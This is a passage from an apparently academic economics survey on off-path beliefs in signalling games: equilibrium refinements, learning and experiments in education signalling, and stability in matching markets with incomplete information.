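The high type likes the third equilibrium best, while the middle type would rather pool at zero. But if the high types left the pool, employers would pay only 1.36 to a worker with no education. The middle types would then follow, because they could get 1.85 by doing so, and this makes the third equilibrium more persuasive than the pool. The reverse argument fails because if the middle types went back to zero, employers would pay 3 to a worker with 1.69 units of education, and the high types would be even happier to stay there.

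Both the pool and the third equilibrium are undefeated. The third can't defeat the pool because the middle type, one of the two types who take 1.69 units, prefers the pool. The pool can't defeat the third because the high type prefers the third.

Zeng proves that the example is typical of signalling games with single crossing and finitely many types, at least among equilibria where no type randomises. The most persuasive equilibrium is the one that gives the highest type her largest equilibrium payoff. Ties are broken by the payoff of the next type down, and so on. Under an extra technical condition, the outcome is unique for almost every prior. Under this rule, a small gain for the highest type can outweigh much larger losses for others. In the example, she gains less than 0.03 by leaving the pool, while the low type's payoff falls from 2.1 to 1 and the average worker's payoff falls from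 2.1 to about 1.68.

The same outcome appears in models of insurance. When the customer moves first by proposing a contract, the intuitive criterion selects the Riley outcome, but when the insurer moves first, economists often use Charles Wilson's 1977 solution instead. Martin Hellwig asked in 1987 why the prediction should depend on who moves first, when both solutions rest on similar intuitions. According to Zeng, persuasiveness selects the same outcome when the customer moves first as Wilson's solution does when the insurer moves first, provided that insurers cannot use profits on one contract to cover losses on another.

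Zeng admits that comparisons between equilibria can be circular outside games with single crossing. In an example he attributes to Kreps, two types can each take a safe payoff of 0.1 or send a second signal, which pays 1 if the receiver recognises the type who sent it. In one equilibrium only the first type sends the second signal, and in another only the second type does. Each of these equilibria is more persuasive than the other. In a third equilibrium both types play safe, because the receiver would guess which type had sent the second signal.

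Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite supply a three-type game with a longer cycle:

| Equilibrium | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Type 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: types 1 and 3 share a signal | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| B: types 1 and 2 share a signal | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| C: types 2 and 3 share a signal | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| D: all types share a signal | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Types 1 and 3 both prefer A to B, types 1 and 2 both prefer B to C, and types 2 and 3 both prefer C to A. A is therefore more persuasive than B, B than C, and C than A, and all three are more persuasive than D. Zeng suggests that players might nevertheless end up at D, because a receiver who saw one of the other signals could reasonably doubt what it meant. He leaves open whether this applies to other games. None of the four equilibria is undefeated either, so the existence theorem in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* cannot cover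 every game.

### Wage offers during education

So far, the worker has committed to an amount of education before any employer responds. But if education takes time, employers can make offers while she is still studying. Andrew Weiss pointed out a difficulty with this in 1983, as did Anat Admati and Motty Perry in 1987. If only high types enrol, employers know on the first day that a student is a high type and should offer her 2 at once, but then low types would enrol for a day as well.

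Noldeke and Van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, analysed this using the same productivities and costs as the running example. Two firms make wage offers at the start of each period, and the student accepts one or stays in school for another period of length Δ. They found that firms may not make an early offer even when they are certain of the student's type. Suppose time is continuous and both firms plan to offer 2 once the student has completed one unit of schooling. If one firm offered her 1.9 earlier, the other would immediately offer 2. She would therefore refuse the 1.9, so neither firm gains by moving first.

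The game has many sequential equilibria, and the off-path belief again determines which ones survive. If firms hold the passive belief after an unexpected refusal, they can offer 1 + λ at the outset and both types accept, because refusing would only add to a worker's costs. Firms can even use beliefs to collude, and the intuitive criterion doesn't rule this out. Both offer slightly less than 1 + λ, and if one raises its offer, the other promises a still higher wage in the next period. High types then wait, so the firm that raised its offer attracts only low types and makes a loss.

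Noldeke and Van Damme restrict beliefs by attributing any unexpected refusal to the high type. Another period of school costs her less than it costs the low type, so the low type strictly prefers to accept any offer the high type is willing to accept. In the terms used here, this is the favourable belief, the opposite of the worst belief. This belief breaks the pool. At λ = 0.9, a high type who turned down 1.9 would get 2 a period later at a cost of Δ/2, so refusing is worthwhile if Δ is below 0.2.

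When Δ is small and school can last long enough, the following happens in every equilibrium that meets the restriction:

1. Firms first offer 1. High types refuse, and low types randomise so that a student who remains is a high type with probability 1 − Δ/2.
2. Firms make no acceptable offer for some time. A high type would refuse anything below 2 − Δ/2, because she could get 2 by waiting one more period. That is also exactly what the average student is worth, so no firm can profit by hiring early.
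3. Eventually firms offer 2 − Δ/2 and everyone accepts. The date may be random, but on average it comes after 1 − Δ/2 units of education.

Low types get a net payoff of 1 whether they accept the first offer or stay. The share of low types who stay is λΔ / [2(1 − λ)(1 − Δ/2)]. At λ = 0.9, this is about 47% when Δ is 0.1 and about 4.5% when Δ is 0.01. Weiss, Admati and Perry were therefore right that the types never separate completely. But as offers become more frequent, the share of low types who stay approaches zero, and expected wages and education approach the least-cost outcome.

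So making the model dynamic doesn't answer Stiglitz. At λ = 0.9 the two types again end up with roughly 1 and 1.5, although both would prefer the pool. The argument for the belief that produces this outcome has the same gap as before. If every worker refused 1.9, hoping to pass for a high type, firms would learn nothing from a refusal and would pay 1.9 one period later.

Starkov reaches a different conclusion with a different restriction, "never dissuaded once convinced". It lets the receiver believe anything after an unexpected action except that she faces a type she has already ruled out. He shows that replacing these beliefs with the harshest ones allowed, which put all the weight on the lowest type not yet ruled out, does not change anyone's payoff or equilibrium behaviour. This applies the replacement argument for the worst belief after every history.

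With two types and very short periods, no action by the high type can then prove who she is. If an action did, the low type could take it for an instant and enjoy the high type's reputation from then on. Signalling can therefore happen only through attrition. A low type who gives herself away takes the action that suits her best at that moment, and she must be indifferent between doing so and continuing to imitate the high type.

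Noldeke and Van Damme's low types fit this description, since some of them always stay in school. The two models differ in how employers behave and what they may believe. Starkov's receiver considers only her current payoff, like a market that always pays a worker her expected productivity, so firms have no understanding to delay a high offer. Because he allows the worst belief, he cannot determine how much the receiver learns. In some equilibria the low type drops out quickly, in others slowly, and in others the two types keep behaving alike, so the receiver learns nothing from their actions.

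## Do people learn or hold the worst belief?

The tests so far concern what an employer *should* conclude from a signal he has never seen. In a real market, some workers are new and don't know how employers respond, so they may try an unusual signal to find out. Employers then see such signals now and then and can learn who sends them. They learn something close to the worst belief if low types do most of the experimenting, and the opposite if high types do.

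### Trying signals to see what happens

Fudenberg and He (2016) model this process in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*. Each period, senders and receivers from large populations meet at random and play the same signalling game. A sender keeps her type for life. After each match, the receiver learns the sender's type, and the sender sees how he responded to her signal but not how he would have responded to a different one. Some players die each period, and newcomers with no experience replace them.

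They introduce the idea with a small game. The sender is equally likely to be a high or a low type. She can enter or stay out, and staying out gives both players 0. If she enters, the receiver chooses Up or Down. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Type | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Low | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

The receiver prefers Up if he thinks an entrant has more than a one-in-three chance of being the high type. Under the worst belief he doesn't choose Up, so both types staying out is an equilibrium. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, because either type would gain from entering if the receiver chose Up, but it fails D1.

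Now suppose one receiver repeatedly faces the same two senders, one of each type. He initially believes that the high type enters 25% of the time and the low type 75%, and he gives each belief the weight of four observations. An entrant would then have a 25% chance of being the high type, so the receiver would play Down. The senders also initially believe that Down is slightly more likely than Up. If they care only about the present, neither ever enters, so the receiver never learns whether his pessimistic beliefs are correct.

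A patient high type enters anyway, because a good response would benefit her in every later period. If both types enter, the receiver's estimate rises from 1/4 to 1/3 after one period and to 3/8 after two, and he switches to Up. If only the high type enters, his estimate rises faster. Fudenberg and He find that, with these starting beliefs, a discount factor of 0.92 is high enough for the high type to end up entering permanently.

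### Which type experiments more

A sender who doesn't know how receivers respond is in the position of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The best plan is to give each signal a number, its *Gittins index*, and send the signal with the highest one. The index is the best average payoff per period that she can expect from using the signal repeatedly and giving up whenever she likes:

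index = max over stopping rules of E[Σ βᵗuₜ] / E[Σ βᵗ],

where uₜ is her payoff the t-th time she sends the signal, both sums run until she stops, and β combines her patience with her chance of surviving to the next period.

Suppose the running example repeats every period with λ = 0.4, and nobody takes any education, so everyone nets 1.4. A newcomer thinks it equally likely that employers always pay 2 for 0.5 units or always pay 1. She would give up after the first low wage, so the average wage she can expect from trying is 1 + 1/(2 − β). Her index is this wage minus her cost of 0.5 units. It exceeds 1.4 for the high type when β is above about 0.46, but for the low type only when β is above about 0.89, so low types experiment only if they are very patient.

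Fudenberg and He call a signal more *type-compatible* with the high type than with the low type if, under any beliefs about the responses to each signal, the high type strictly prefers to send it whenever the low type is willing to. They prove that this is equivalent to the same ranking of Gittins indices at every level of patience, as long as both types hold the same beliefs. The types' beliefs soon diverge because the types try different signals and see different responses, but the more compatible type still sends the signal at least as often over her lifetime.

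Receivers who have seen enough of these experiments will therefore not lower their estimate of the high type when they see the signal:

μ(m) / [1 − μ(m)] ≥ λ / (1 − λ), or simply μ(m) ≥ λ.

The rule applies if some response to m would make the high type better off than she is in equilibrium. Otherwise, she may rarely try m, and receivers may not learn which types do.

Senders can experiment often enough to teach receivers even if experiments are a tiny share of their play. Suppose senders live for 10,000 periods and each high type tries a signal 50 times, which is 0.5% of a high type's choices. If 40% of senders are high types, a receiver who lives equally long will see high types send the signal about 20 times. In the limit that the theorem covers, the number of experiments grows without bound while their share of play goes to zero.

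This is enough to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche for fear of the bully. Beer is more compatible with surly strangers, who make up nine tenths of the population. An experienced bully therefore thinks a beer drinker is at least 90% likely to be surly and leaves him alone.

### What experience allows employers to believe

If workers can choose only between no education and a degree, the degree is more compatible with the high type and no education with the low type. Employers can therefore hold the worst belief about a worker who unexpectedly lacks a degree, but not about one who unexpectedly has one. D1 shifts beliefs in the same direction but requires employers to be certain that the worker is the more compatible type, whereas type compatibility requires only that they think that type at least as likely as under the prior.

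With more education levels, type compatibility restricts beliefs only at the highest and lowest levels. Suppose a newcomer expects a wage of 1 with no education, 1.5 with 0.4 units and 1.8 with 0.8 units. A low type would choose 0.4 units and net 1.1. A high type would net 1.3 from 0.4 units but 1.4 from 0.8, so she would experiment with 0.8. Under other expectations, only high types would choose 0.4 units. Type compatibility therefore doesn't rank the types at 0.4 units, and the worst belief remains possible there.

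A second, stronger theorem covers equilibria in which receivers have a strict best response to each signal that senders normally use. If the low type could not gain from an unused signal under any response and the high type could, the high type experiments with it so much more often that receivers who see it come to ignore the low type altogether. Learning then leads to equilibria that satisfy the intuitive criterion. In the two-type education game with a fine grid of levels, this leaves roughly the least-cost separating outcome.

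The theorem also bears on Stiglitz's objection, in which high types leave a pool at zero for 0.15 units when λ = 0.9. Low types have little reason to keep trying 0.15 units, because even a wage of 2 would leave them worse off than in the pool, so employers learn to pay about 2 for 0.15 units. Too few workers experiment to change what employers think of everybody else. High types then do better by leaving the pool permanently, so the pool cannot last, even though both types prefer it to least-cost separation. Stiglitz's chain of reactions doesn't protect the pool, because each high type responds to wages she has received and doesn't consider what will happen if others follow her.

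These results need conditions that a real job market may not meet. Senders must be patient, because otherwise mistaken beliefs can go untested, as in Spence's remark about groups that employers drive out of a market. Receivers must eventually learn the sender's type. They usually do when the type affects their payoff, but Fudenberg and He note that many outcomes can persist if receivers observe neither the type nor their own payoff. Senders must also play repeatedly, while most people choose their education once. An extension lets some senders watch other people's matches, which is closer to the position of a student who sees how her cousins fared, but even those senders play repeatedly.

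### Knowing what the other side wants

In the first model, a newcomer doesn't know the receiver's payoffs, so she may try a signal hoping for a response he would never choose. A follow-up, *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017), assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and expects it not to act against its own interests.

This knowledge can make pessimistic beliefs harder to sustain. In one example, a strong or weak sender chooses whether to enter, and one of the receiver's possible responses is never in the receiver's own interest. Weak senders like that response more than strong senders do. If senders think the receiver might choose it, weak senders can be the ones who experiment more with entering, which gives the receiver good reason to distrust entrants. Once senders rule that response out, strong senders experiment more, and the equilibrium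 in which everyone stays out disappears.

Senders who know the receiver's payoffs may also leave his belief untested. In another example, both types of sender get 2 from their usual signal. One type could get 5 from the alternative, but only if the receiver responded in a way that would hurt him. If a sender of this type doesn't know his payoffs, she tries the alternative, and he learns that it comes from her type. If she knows them, she doesn't try it. The other type doesn't either, because it could get at most 1. The receiver then keeps whatever belief he started with about who would send the alternative.

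The paper gives its own version of the useless job requirement. Half the workers are high types, and low, medium and high wages are worth 0, 6 and 9. Workers enjoy college, which adds 2 to a high type's payoff and 1 to a low type's, while a PhD subtracts 2 and 4 respectively. In one equilibrium everyone goes to college and earns the medium wage, and the paper proves that patient learning can lead to this equilibrium.

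In another equilibrium, everyone gets a PhD because employers pay the low wage to anyone who doesn't. Learning requires only that employers give a worker with no degree at most a 50% chance of being a high type. The worst belief, certainty that she is a low type, meets this condition, so the theory doesn't rule out the equilibrium. But experience doesn't have to produce that belief, because the passive belief meets the condition too. The passive belief would justify a medium wage, and both types would then abandon the PhD, which nets them only 4 and 2.

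### When receivers start out trusting

The usual argument for the intuitive criterion relies on an imagined speech by the deviator. In *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, Clark and Fudenberg (2021) let senders make such a speech by sending a message with each signal, such as "I am a high type". The message has no direct effect on payoffs. Receivers are *initially trusting*, meaning they act on such a claim until they have met someone who made it falsely. Senders play many more rounds than receivers, so most receivers meet only experienced senders who have stopped experimenting.

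A type is *justified* for an unused signal if some response would make her willing to send it without making any other type strictly prefer to send it. In a *justified communication equilibrium*, every signal has at least one message after which the receiver responds as if he faced a justified type. Clark and Fudenberg prove that every stable outcome of their learning process has this property.

In the education game, the answers are the same as under D1, because all types rank wages alike. In the least-cost outcome, a wage between 1.5 and 1.75 for 0.5 units of education would attract only the low type, and no wage would attract only the high type. The low type is therefore the only justified type, and employers hold the worst belief. If everyone pools at zero education with λ = 0.4, a wage between 1.45 and 1.5 for 0.1 units would attract only the high type. Low types then have no reason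 to copy her claim to be a high type, so employers keep trusting it and the pool breaks up.

Whether the worst belief persists depends largely on whether receivers trust what senders say. Clark and Fudenberg describe a game in which one type of sender always prefers to stay out and the other would enter if the receiver recognised her. If receivers at first assume that any entrant is the type who should have stayed out, whatever she says, both types can stay out indefinitely. Entrants are so rare that most receivers never meet enough of them to change their minds, and almost every sender learns that entering leaves her worse off. The worst belief is wrong in this case, but it persists because it deters the senders who could correct it.

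In another of their examples, most of the people who hold the worst belief are right. The example changes the earlier hiring game, in which a firm of high, medium or low quality may hire a worker who then chooses her effort. A high-quality firm now loses 5 instead of 2 when the worker makes a low effort, and workers want to make a high effort for medium-quality firms as well as high-quality ones. Suppose a fifth of workers would make a high effort if hired and the rest a low effort. Low-quality firms then break even (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0), while medium-quality firms lose 1.6 and high-quality firms lose 0.8.

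Low-quality firms therefore keep experimenting with hiring long after the others have stopped. Most workers who have had a job before had it at a low-quality firm, so they make little effort. Newcomers trust the firm's claims and work hard. The resulting mix of high and low effort keeps the better firms from hiring, and in the long run hardly any firm hires.

D1 rules out this outcome because the criterion allows only mixtures that are optimal under a single belief, and no belief makes both high and low effort optimal. In a population, workers can hold different beliefs, so some can choose high effort while others choose low effort.

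The assumption that senders have more experience than receivers fits large firms that make offers to many workers, but not Spence's market, where a recruiter sees far more applicants than an applicant sees recruiters. When receivers have more experience, Clark and Fudenberg show that stable outcomes are perfect Bayesian equilibria, but they don't know whether learning restricts the outcomes further.

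### Rare signals in the laboratory

Experiments can show what people do after unexpected signals, but laboratory signals are seldom strictly off-path, because participants make mistakes and get curious. Suppose that in 200 choices by workers, 80 of them by high types, one high type and five low types take 0.8 units of education. The correct probability that a worker with 0.8 units is a high type is then 1/6. An employer who offers her a low wage may simply be applying Bayes' rule to what he has seen.

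An employer also can't learn much from six observations. If 40% of the workers who choose 0.8 units were high types, a sample of six would still include at most one high type 23% of the time. So an employer's initial suspicions can matter even after a signal has appeared. If nobody sends the signal, there is no response to record unless the experimenter asks receivers beforehand what they would do or believe.

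Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, compared successively stricter tests of equilibria. Their games have two equally likely types, three signals and three responses. Six of the games have two equilibria, one of which passes a stricter test than the other. For their game on the intuitive criterion, the table gives the payoffs from the two signals that matter, with the sender's payoff first.

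| Signal and type | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A, type 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Signal A, type 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Signal B, type 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Signal B, type 2 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 6 |

In one equilibrium, both types send B and the receiver chooses response 3. He would answer A with response 1, which makes sense only if he believes the probability that type 1 sent it is at least 2/3. But type 1 gets a payoff of 3 in this equilibrium and could get at most 2 from A, so the intuitive criterion rejects the equilibrium. In the other equilibrium, both types send A and the receiver chooses response 2. He would answer B with response 1, which makes sense only if he believes the probability that type 1 sent it is at least 5/7. The criterion allows this belief because type 1 could gain by sending B.

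Response 1 is the worst response for both types after either signal, so both equilibria depend on a punishing belief. If participants settle on A, they may still be pessimistic about unexpected signals and have only stopped suspecting a type that had nothing to gain from sending one.

Banks and colleagues report that participants tended towards the more refined equilibrium in the games for tests up to divinity. In the games for tests beyond divinity, they did so only in the one designed to test stability, where they clearly preferred the stable equilibrium. Receivers' actions tended to match equilibrium outcomes, but the researchers could identify no rule behind senders' choices. Because the data record choices, beliefs can be inferred only within ranges. For example, a receiver who chooses response 1 after signal A could assign type 1 any probability from two thirds to one.

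The payoffs may explain where the pattern broke. In the game for universal divinity, the test one step stricter than divinity, the less refined equilibrium gives both types a payoff of 3, while the more refined one gives them 2. The passive belief also supports the less refined equilibrium, so participants who preferred it need not have held the worst belief. In the stability game, the more refined equilibrium gives both types the higher payoff, 3 instead of 2.

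### How play gets there

A laboratory group can also reach an equilibrium that depends on an implausible belief because of what happened in its first few rounds. Suppose low types happen to try an unusual signal early on. Receivers learn to punish it, and both types of sender stop using it. Receivers then get no further evidence that could change their minds, even though high types might have had more to gain from the signal.

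Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, tested whether the way play adjusts affects which equilibrium people reach, by changing payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. One type of game had two Nash equilibria, only one of them sequential. The other had two sequential equilibria, only one of which satisfied equilibrium dominance, the principle behind the intuitive criterion. In both types, the payoff changes altered how play adjusted over time, and in some versions the less refined equilibrium was more common, results that a test based only on the set of equilibria can't predict.

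*Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* compares Brandts and Holt's account of belief formation with a more general learning model by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho. Brandts and Holt's account correctly predicts the direction in which people switch strategies but not how fast. The general model predicts the speed better.

The conflict between the intuitive criterion and players' common interest also shows up in experiments. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms that knew their own value sought money from investors and could burn some of their own money as a signal. Equilibrium dominance often predicted badly when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. The outcome seemed to depend on how much a more valuable firm could earn by deviating and successfully signalling its type. Investors based their bids mainly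 on expectations formed by watching firms' earlier signals.

In the education game, when everyone pools at zero, the high type can distinguish herself with just over 1 − λ units of education, which would raise her payoff by almost (1 − λ)/2. That gain is about 0.3 when λ is 0.4 but only about 0.05 when λ is 0.9. The intuitive criterion rejects the pool in both cases, but if workers behaved like the firms in that experiment, pools would be fragile when high types are rare and fairly durable when they are common.

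### Do people suspect silence?

Disclosure experiments come closest to measuring the worst belief directly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave senders private information that they could reveal or withhold, and recorded the actions and stated beliefs of senders and receivers. If receivers had been as sceptical as the unravelling argument assumes, senders would have gained nothing by withholding bad news.

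Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average. Receivers acted largely in line with their own stated beliefs, but when they did not get repeated feedback, many held beliefs that were too generous to silent senders. The stated beliefs matter because a generous response to silence could otherwise come from kindness or confusion about the payoffs.

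The example of students with grade averages spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 shows how feedback could help employers learn the worst belief. Suppose employers first assume that silent students average 3.0, the average for all students. Students below 3.0 then stay silent, and their true average is 2.5. Once employers learn this, only students below 2.5 stay silent, and the average falls to 2.25. The employers' error halves each time, and their belief moves towards the worst one, 2.0.

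This works because some students are silent at every stage, so employers always get new evidence about what silence means. Once workers stop choosing a level of education, employers get no new evidence about it, and their beliefs can stay too pessimistic or too generous for as long as nobody chooses it again.

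## What does the worst belief mean for a stable matching?

In a matching market, a worker and a firm are a blocking pair if both would gain by leaving their current partners for each other. A matching is stable when no pair can block it and nobody would rather be unmatched. If everyone knows everyone's type, blocking pairs can be found by simple addition. Suppose a worker nets 3 from her job, another firm nets 4 from its worker, and the two could produce 8 together. That is more than the 7 they get now, so they can split it so that both gain, and the matching is unstable.

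When the firm can't see the worker's type, adding up payoffs is no longer enough to tell whether the pair would block. Suppose a firm with a vacancy meets a worker whose productivity is 1 or 2, as in the running example. She earns 1.3 elsewhere and would move for 1.35. The firm would gain 0.65 from a high type and lose 0.35 on a low type. Either type would welcome the raise, so the firm learns nothing from her willingness to move. The pair blocks only if the firm gives the high type a probability above 0.35.

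The firm can't just use the prior, because the existing matching is itself evidence about types. Liu (2020), in *Stability and Bayesian Consistency in Two-Sided Markets*, gives an example with one worker and two firms. The worker produces 2 at firm 1 and 5 at firm 2, whatever her type. Working costs type A 1 at firm 1 and 3 at firm 2, and it costs type B 0 at firm 1 and 4 at firm 2. If type B worked at firm 2, she would net at most 1, and firm 1 could hire her away with a wage of 1.5. If type A worked at firm 1, she would also net at most 1, and firm 2 could hire her away with a wage of 4.5. So in every stable matching, type A works at firm 2 and type B works at firm 1. Anyone who sees where she works then knows her type, even if that type was very unlikely under the prior.

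### Excluding types in rounds

Liu, Mailath and colleagues (2013), in *Stable Matching with Incomplete Information*, define stability without choosing a belief. In their model, firms' types are public, each firm knows the type of the worker it employs, and everyone can see who works where and for what payment. An outcome consists of the workers' types together with the matching and the payments. A worker and a firm block it, at some new payment, if the worker gains and the firm gains under every assignment of types that

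- belongs to an outcome not yet excluded;
- agrees with what the firm knows about its own worker;
- would make this worker want to move.

We start with every outcome in which no one would rather be unmatched. The first round removes every outcome that some pair blocks. Firms then have fewer possibilities to worry about, so more pairs may be able to block in the next round. The outcomes that survive every round are stable.

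*Matching with Incomplete Information* (Liu 2023) works through an example with firms of types 2, 4 and 5 and three workers, one each of types 1, 2 and 3. A matched worker and firm each get half the product of their types, before any payment between them. A negative payment means the worker pays the firm.

| | Worker A at firm 2 | Worker B at firm 4 | Worker C at firm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to worker | 0 | 2 | −2 |
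| Actual types | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Payoffs (worker, firm) | 1, 1 | 8, 4 | 3, 7 |
| Types that firm 4 might fear | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Payoffs in that case | 2, 2 | 8, 4 | 0.5, 4.5 |

With complete information, firm 4 and worker C would block the matching. The firm now gets 4 and C gets 3, for a total of 7, but they could produce 8 together. If C paid the firm 0.5, she would net 3.5 and the firm 4.5.

But firm 4 knows only that its own worker is type 3, so C could be type 1, in which case the firm would net 2.5 from her instead of its current 4. Her willingness to move doesn't rule this out, because a type-1 worker would pay up to 1.5 for the move and a type-2 worker only up to 1. So firm 4 might refuse in the first round, and the outcome survives.

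Firm 4 should next ask whether the matching could be stable if C were type 1, which is the case it fears. In that case, firm 5 would know C's type and would know that every other worker was at least type 2. Firm 5 could hire worker A without any payment and get at least 5 instead of 4.5, while A would get 5 instead of 2. They would block the matching whatever firm 5 believed about A, so the first round excludes the case in which C is type 1. Firm 4 feared only that case, so in the second round it hires C, and the matching in the table is unstable.

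### What survives the rounds

A stable outcome always exists. The possibilities a firm considers always include the actual types, so a pair that blocks under this definition would also block if everyone knew the types. No round therefore eliminates an outcome that is stable under complete information, and such an outcome exists for every assignment of types.

Many other outcomes can also be stable under this definition, because a single unfavourable possibility is enough to stop a block. But Liu and colleagues prove that every stable outcome maximises total surplus if two conditions hold. First, payoffs must rise with both partners' types. Second, the worker's payoff and the pair's surplus must be strictly *supermodular*, meaning that a better worker adds more at a better firm. Surplus is then highest when the best workers are at the best firms.

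Supermodularity works here much as single crossing does in the education game. In the three-worker example, a type-2 worker at firm 2 would give up almost 2 to move to firm 4, while a type-1 worker would give up less than 1. If firm 4 asks a worker to give up 1.5, it can be sure that anyone who accepts is at least type 2. A worker can thus prove that her type is at least a certain level by taking a pay cut to join a better firm. Worker C was moving to a worse firm, and lower types are more eager to make that kind of move, so firm 4 needed a second round to rule out type 1.

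Without strict supermodularity, an inefficient matching can remain stable indefinitely because a firm fears that a worker is a low type. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a worker gets the sum of the two types and a firm gets their product. A type-1 firm employs a type-3 worker, a type-2 firm employs a type-2 worker, and there are no payments. Total surplus is 15, and it would be 16 if the workers swapped jobs. The type-2 firm now gets 4 and could get 6 from the type-3 worker, but it thinks she may be type 1, in which case it would get 2. Either type would give up anything less than 1 to move, so the firm can't use a payment to tell them apart. If she were type 1, the existing matching would be efficient and stable, so no later round rules out that she is type 1.

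To break this matching, the better firm only has to give type 3 a probability above one quarter. It then expects to gain by hiring her in return for a payment of almost 1. The matching counts as stable because the definition allows for the firm giving type 3 a probability of one quarter or less.

Stable payments can also differ from those under complete information even when the matching is the same, because firms remain unsure about workers they don't employ and so compete less for them. Liu and colleagues note that this matters if people invest in their skills before entering the market, since the payments determine the return on that investment. They also show that payoffs stay close to the complete-information ones when there is little uncertainty.

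### A minimum without a pessimist

A firm's expected payoff is an average over types, so the firm gains under every belief exactly when it gains from every type that remains possible. To apply the definition, we therefore need to check only the worst remaining type. The same shortcut appeared in signalling games, where checking the worst belief shows whether any belief could deter a deviation.

The firms have ordinary beliefs and maximise expected profit, but the analyst doesn't know their beliefs and so rejects an outcome only when a block is certain to succeed. Similarly, game theorists delete a strategy that is not a best response to any belief, without assuming that the player holds every possible belief or the most pessimistic one. The shortcut makes it look as if firms expect the worst, and Pomatto (2022), in *Stable matching under forward-induction reasoning*, and Wang (2022), in *Essays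 on Games with Incomplete Information*, both describe the definition as worst-case reasoning by firms. Liu warns against this interpretation.

The interpretations give different answers when a firm is also unsure about its current worker. Suppose the worker and an applicant went to the same school, whose quality is unknown. If the school is bad, the worker is worth 1 and the applicant 1.5. If it is good, they are worth 2 and 2.5. At equal pay, the firm gains 0.5 by switching, whatever it believes about the school. But it would refuse to switch if it compared the applicant's lowest possible value, 1.5, with the current worker's highest, 2.

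Uncertainty about current workers also complicates *individual rationality*, the requirement that nobody would rather be unmatched. Some later papers apply a worst-case test to it, and Liu objects that this makes the stability concept more permissive. "Worst" here has to mean the case least favourable to leaving. (A firm that kept its worker only if even the lowest type was worth her wage would be applying a stricter test.)

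Suppose a firm pays 1.5 to a worker whose productivity is 1 or 2. It would gain by dismissing a low type but not a high type, so it has no clear reason to dismiss her. Suppose also that a rival has a vacancy in which a high type would produce 3 and a low type 1. The rival's work is unpleasant and costs the high type 0.5 and the low type 1. At a wage of 2.25, the rival would attract only the high type, who would net 1.75 there, while the low type would net 1.25 and stay where she is. A high type would therefore have left already. The first round excludes the possibility that the worker is a high type, and in the second round the firm realises that it is paying 1.5 for a productivity of 1.

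A test of individual rationality fixed at the outset never uses this information. The firm would keep employing the low type because she might be a high type, even though the rest of the analysis has ruled that out. Liu's remedy is to rule out dismissals and blocks in the same rounds. He leaves open when the resulting outcomes match better workers with better firms.

### Two fears that cannot both be right

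Another problem with checking each block separately is that the beliefs that deter different blocks may contradict one another. Liu shows this with an example of three firms and one worker who cares only about her wage.

| | Output at firm 1 | Output at firm 2 | Output at firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Type B | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose she works for firm 1. If firm 2 is certain that she is type A and firm 3 is certain that she is type B, each expects her to produce nothing if it hires her. Neither makes an offer, so the matching is stable at any wage from 0 to 2. It also remains stable after the rounds of exclusion, because for each rival there is a type it would regret hiring. At least one of firms 2 and 3 must be wrong, and 3 of the possible 5 units of output are lost.

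Suppose the two rivals share a belief that gives type A probability q. Firm 2 expects an output of 5(1 − q) and firm 3 expects 5q. These add up to 5, so at least one rival expects 2.5 or more. Firm 1 can't pay more than 2, so that rival can offer 2.25 and still expect a profit, and either type would accept. Working for firm 1 is not stable, then, under any shared belief. If q is 0.4, for example, firm 2 can hire her at a wage between 2 and 3, and nobody will outbid it.

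The assumption that rivals agree is reasonable in this case. The rivals started with the same prior and saw the same matching, and since both types want the higher wage, neither rival learns anything from her interest in an offer. Liu nevertheless calls the assumption a refinement, a restriction on off-path beliefs that the basic definition of stability doesn't include.

Even a single firm can hold beliefs that contradict each other. In one of Wang's examples, a firm has one vacancy and two applicants, and it knows at least one is a high type. A high type would produce 16 at a cost to herself of 5, and a low type would produce 1 at a cost of 2. The rounds of exclusion allow the firm to suspect each applicant in turn of being the low type, and it then hires neither.

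But suppose the firm has to hold one belief about both applicants. Either type would accept a wage of 6, so the firm learns nothing when an applicant accepts. If x is the probability that the first applicant is a low type, the firm expects to gain x + 16(1 − x) − 6 from hiring her, so it turns her down only if x is at least 2/3. The same is true of the second applicant. They can't both be low types, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and the firm must want to hire at least one of them.

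Wang's *rationalizable stability* imposes this requirement in each round. An outcome survives a round if each firm can hold one coherent system of beliefs under which it has no reason to block, even after updating when a worker's willingness to move is informative. The firm must also learn from refused offers. If it would have hired a low type, and the worker refuses an offer that a low type would have accepted, the firm must conclude that she is not a low type.

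### Beliefs that follow from the prior

Liu goes further and derives all the beliefs that matter from the prior. He starts with a *matching function* M, which assigns a matching and payments to each possible profile of types and which everyone in the market understands. Firms then update twice:

1. When they observe a matching z, they keep only the type profiles that lead to it, a set written M⁻¹(z).
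2. When a worker would accept a firm's offer, that firm also drops the profiles in which she wouldn't gain. Call the profiles in which she would gain D.

After an offer that she would accept, the probability of a profile t in both sets is

β(t | offer) = β⁰(t) / Σ β⁰(s),

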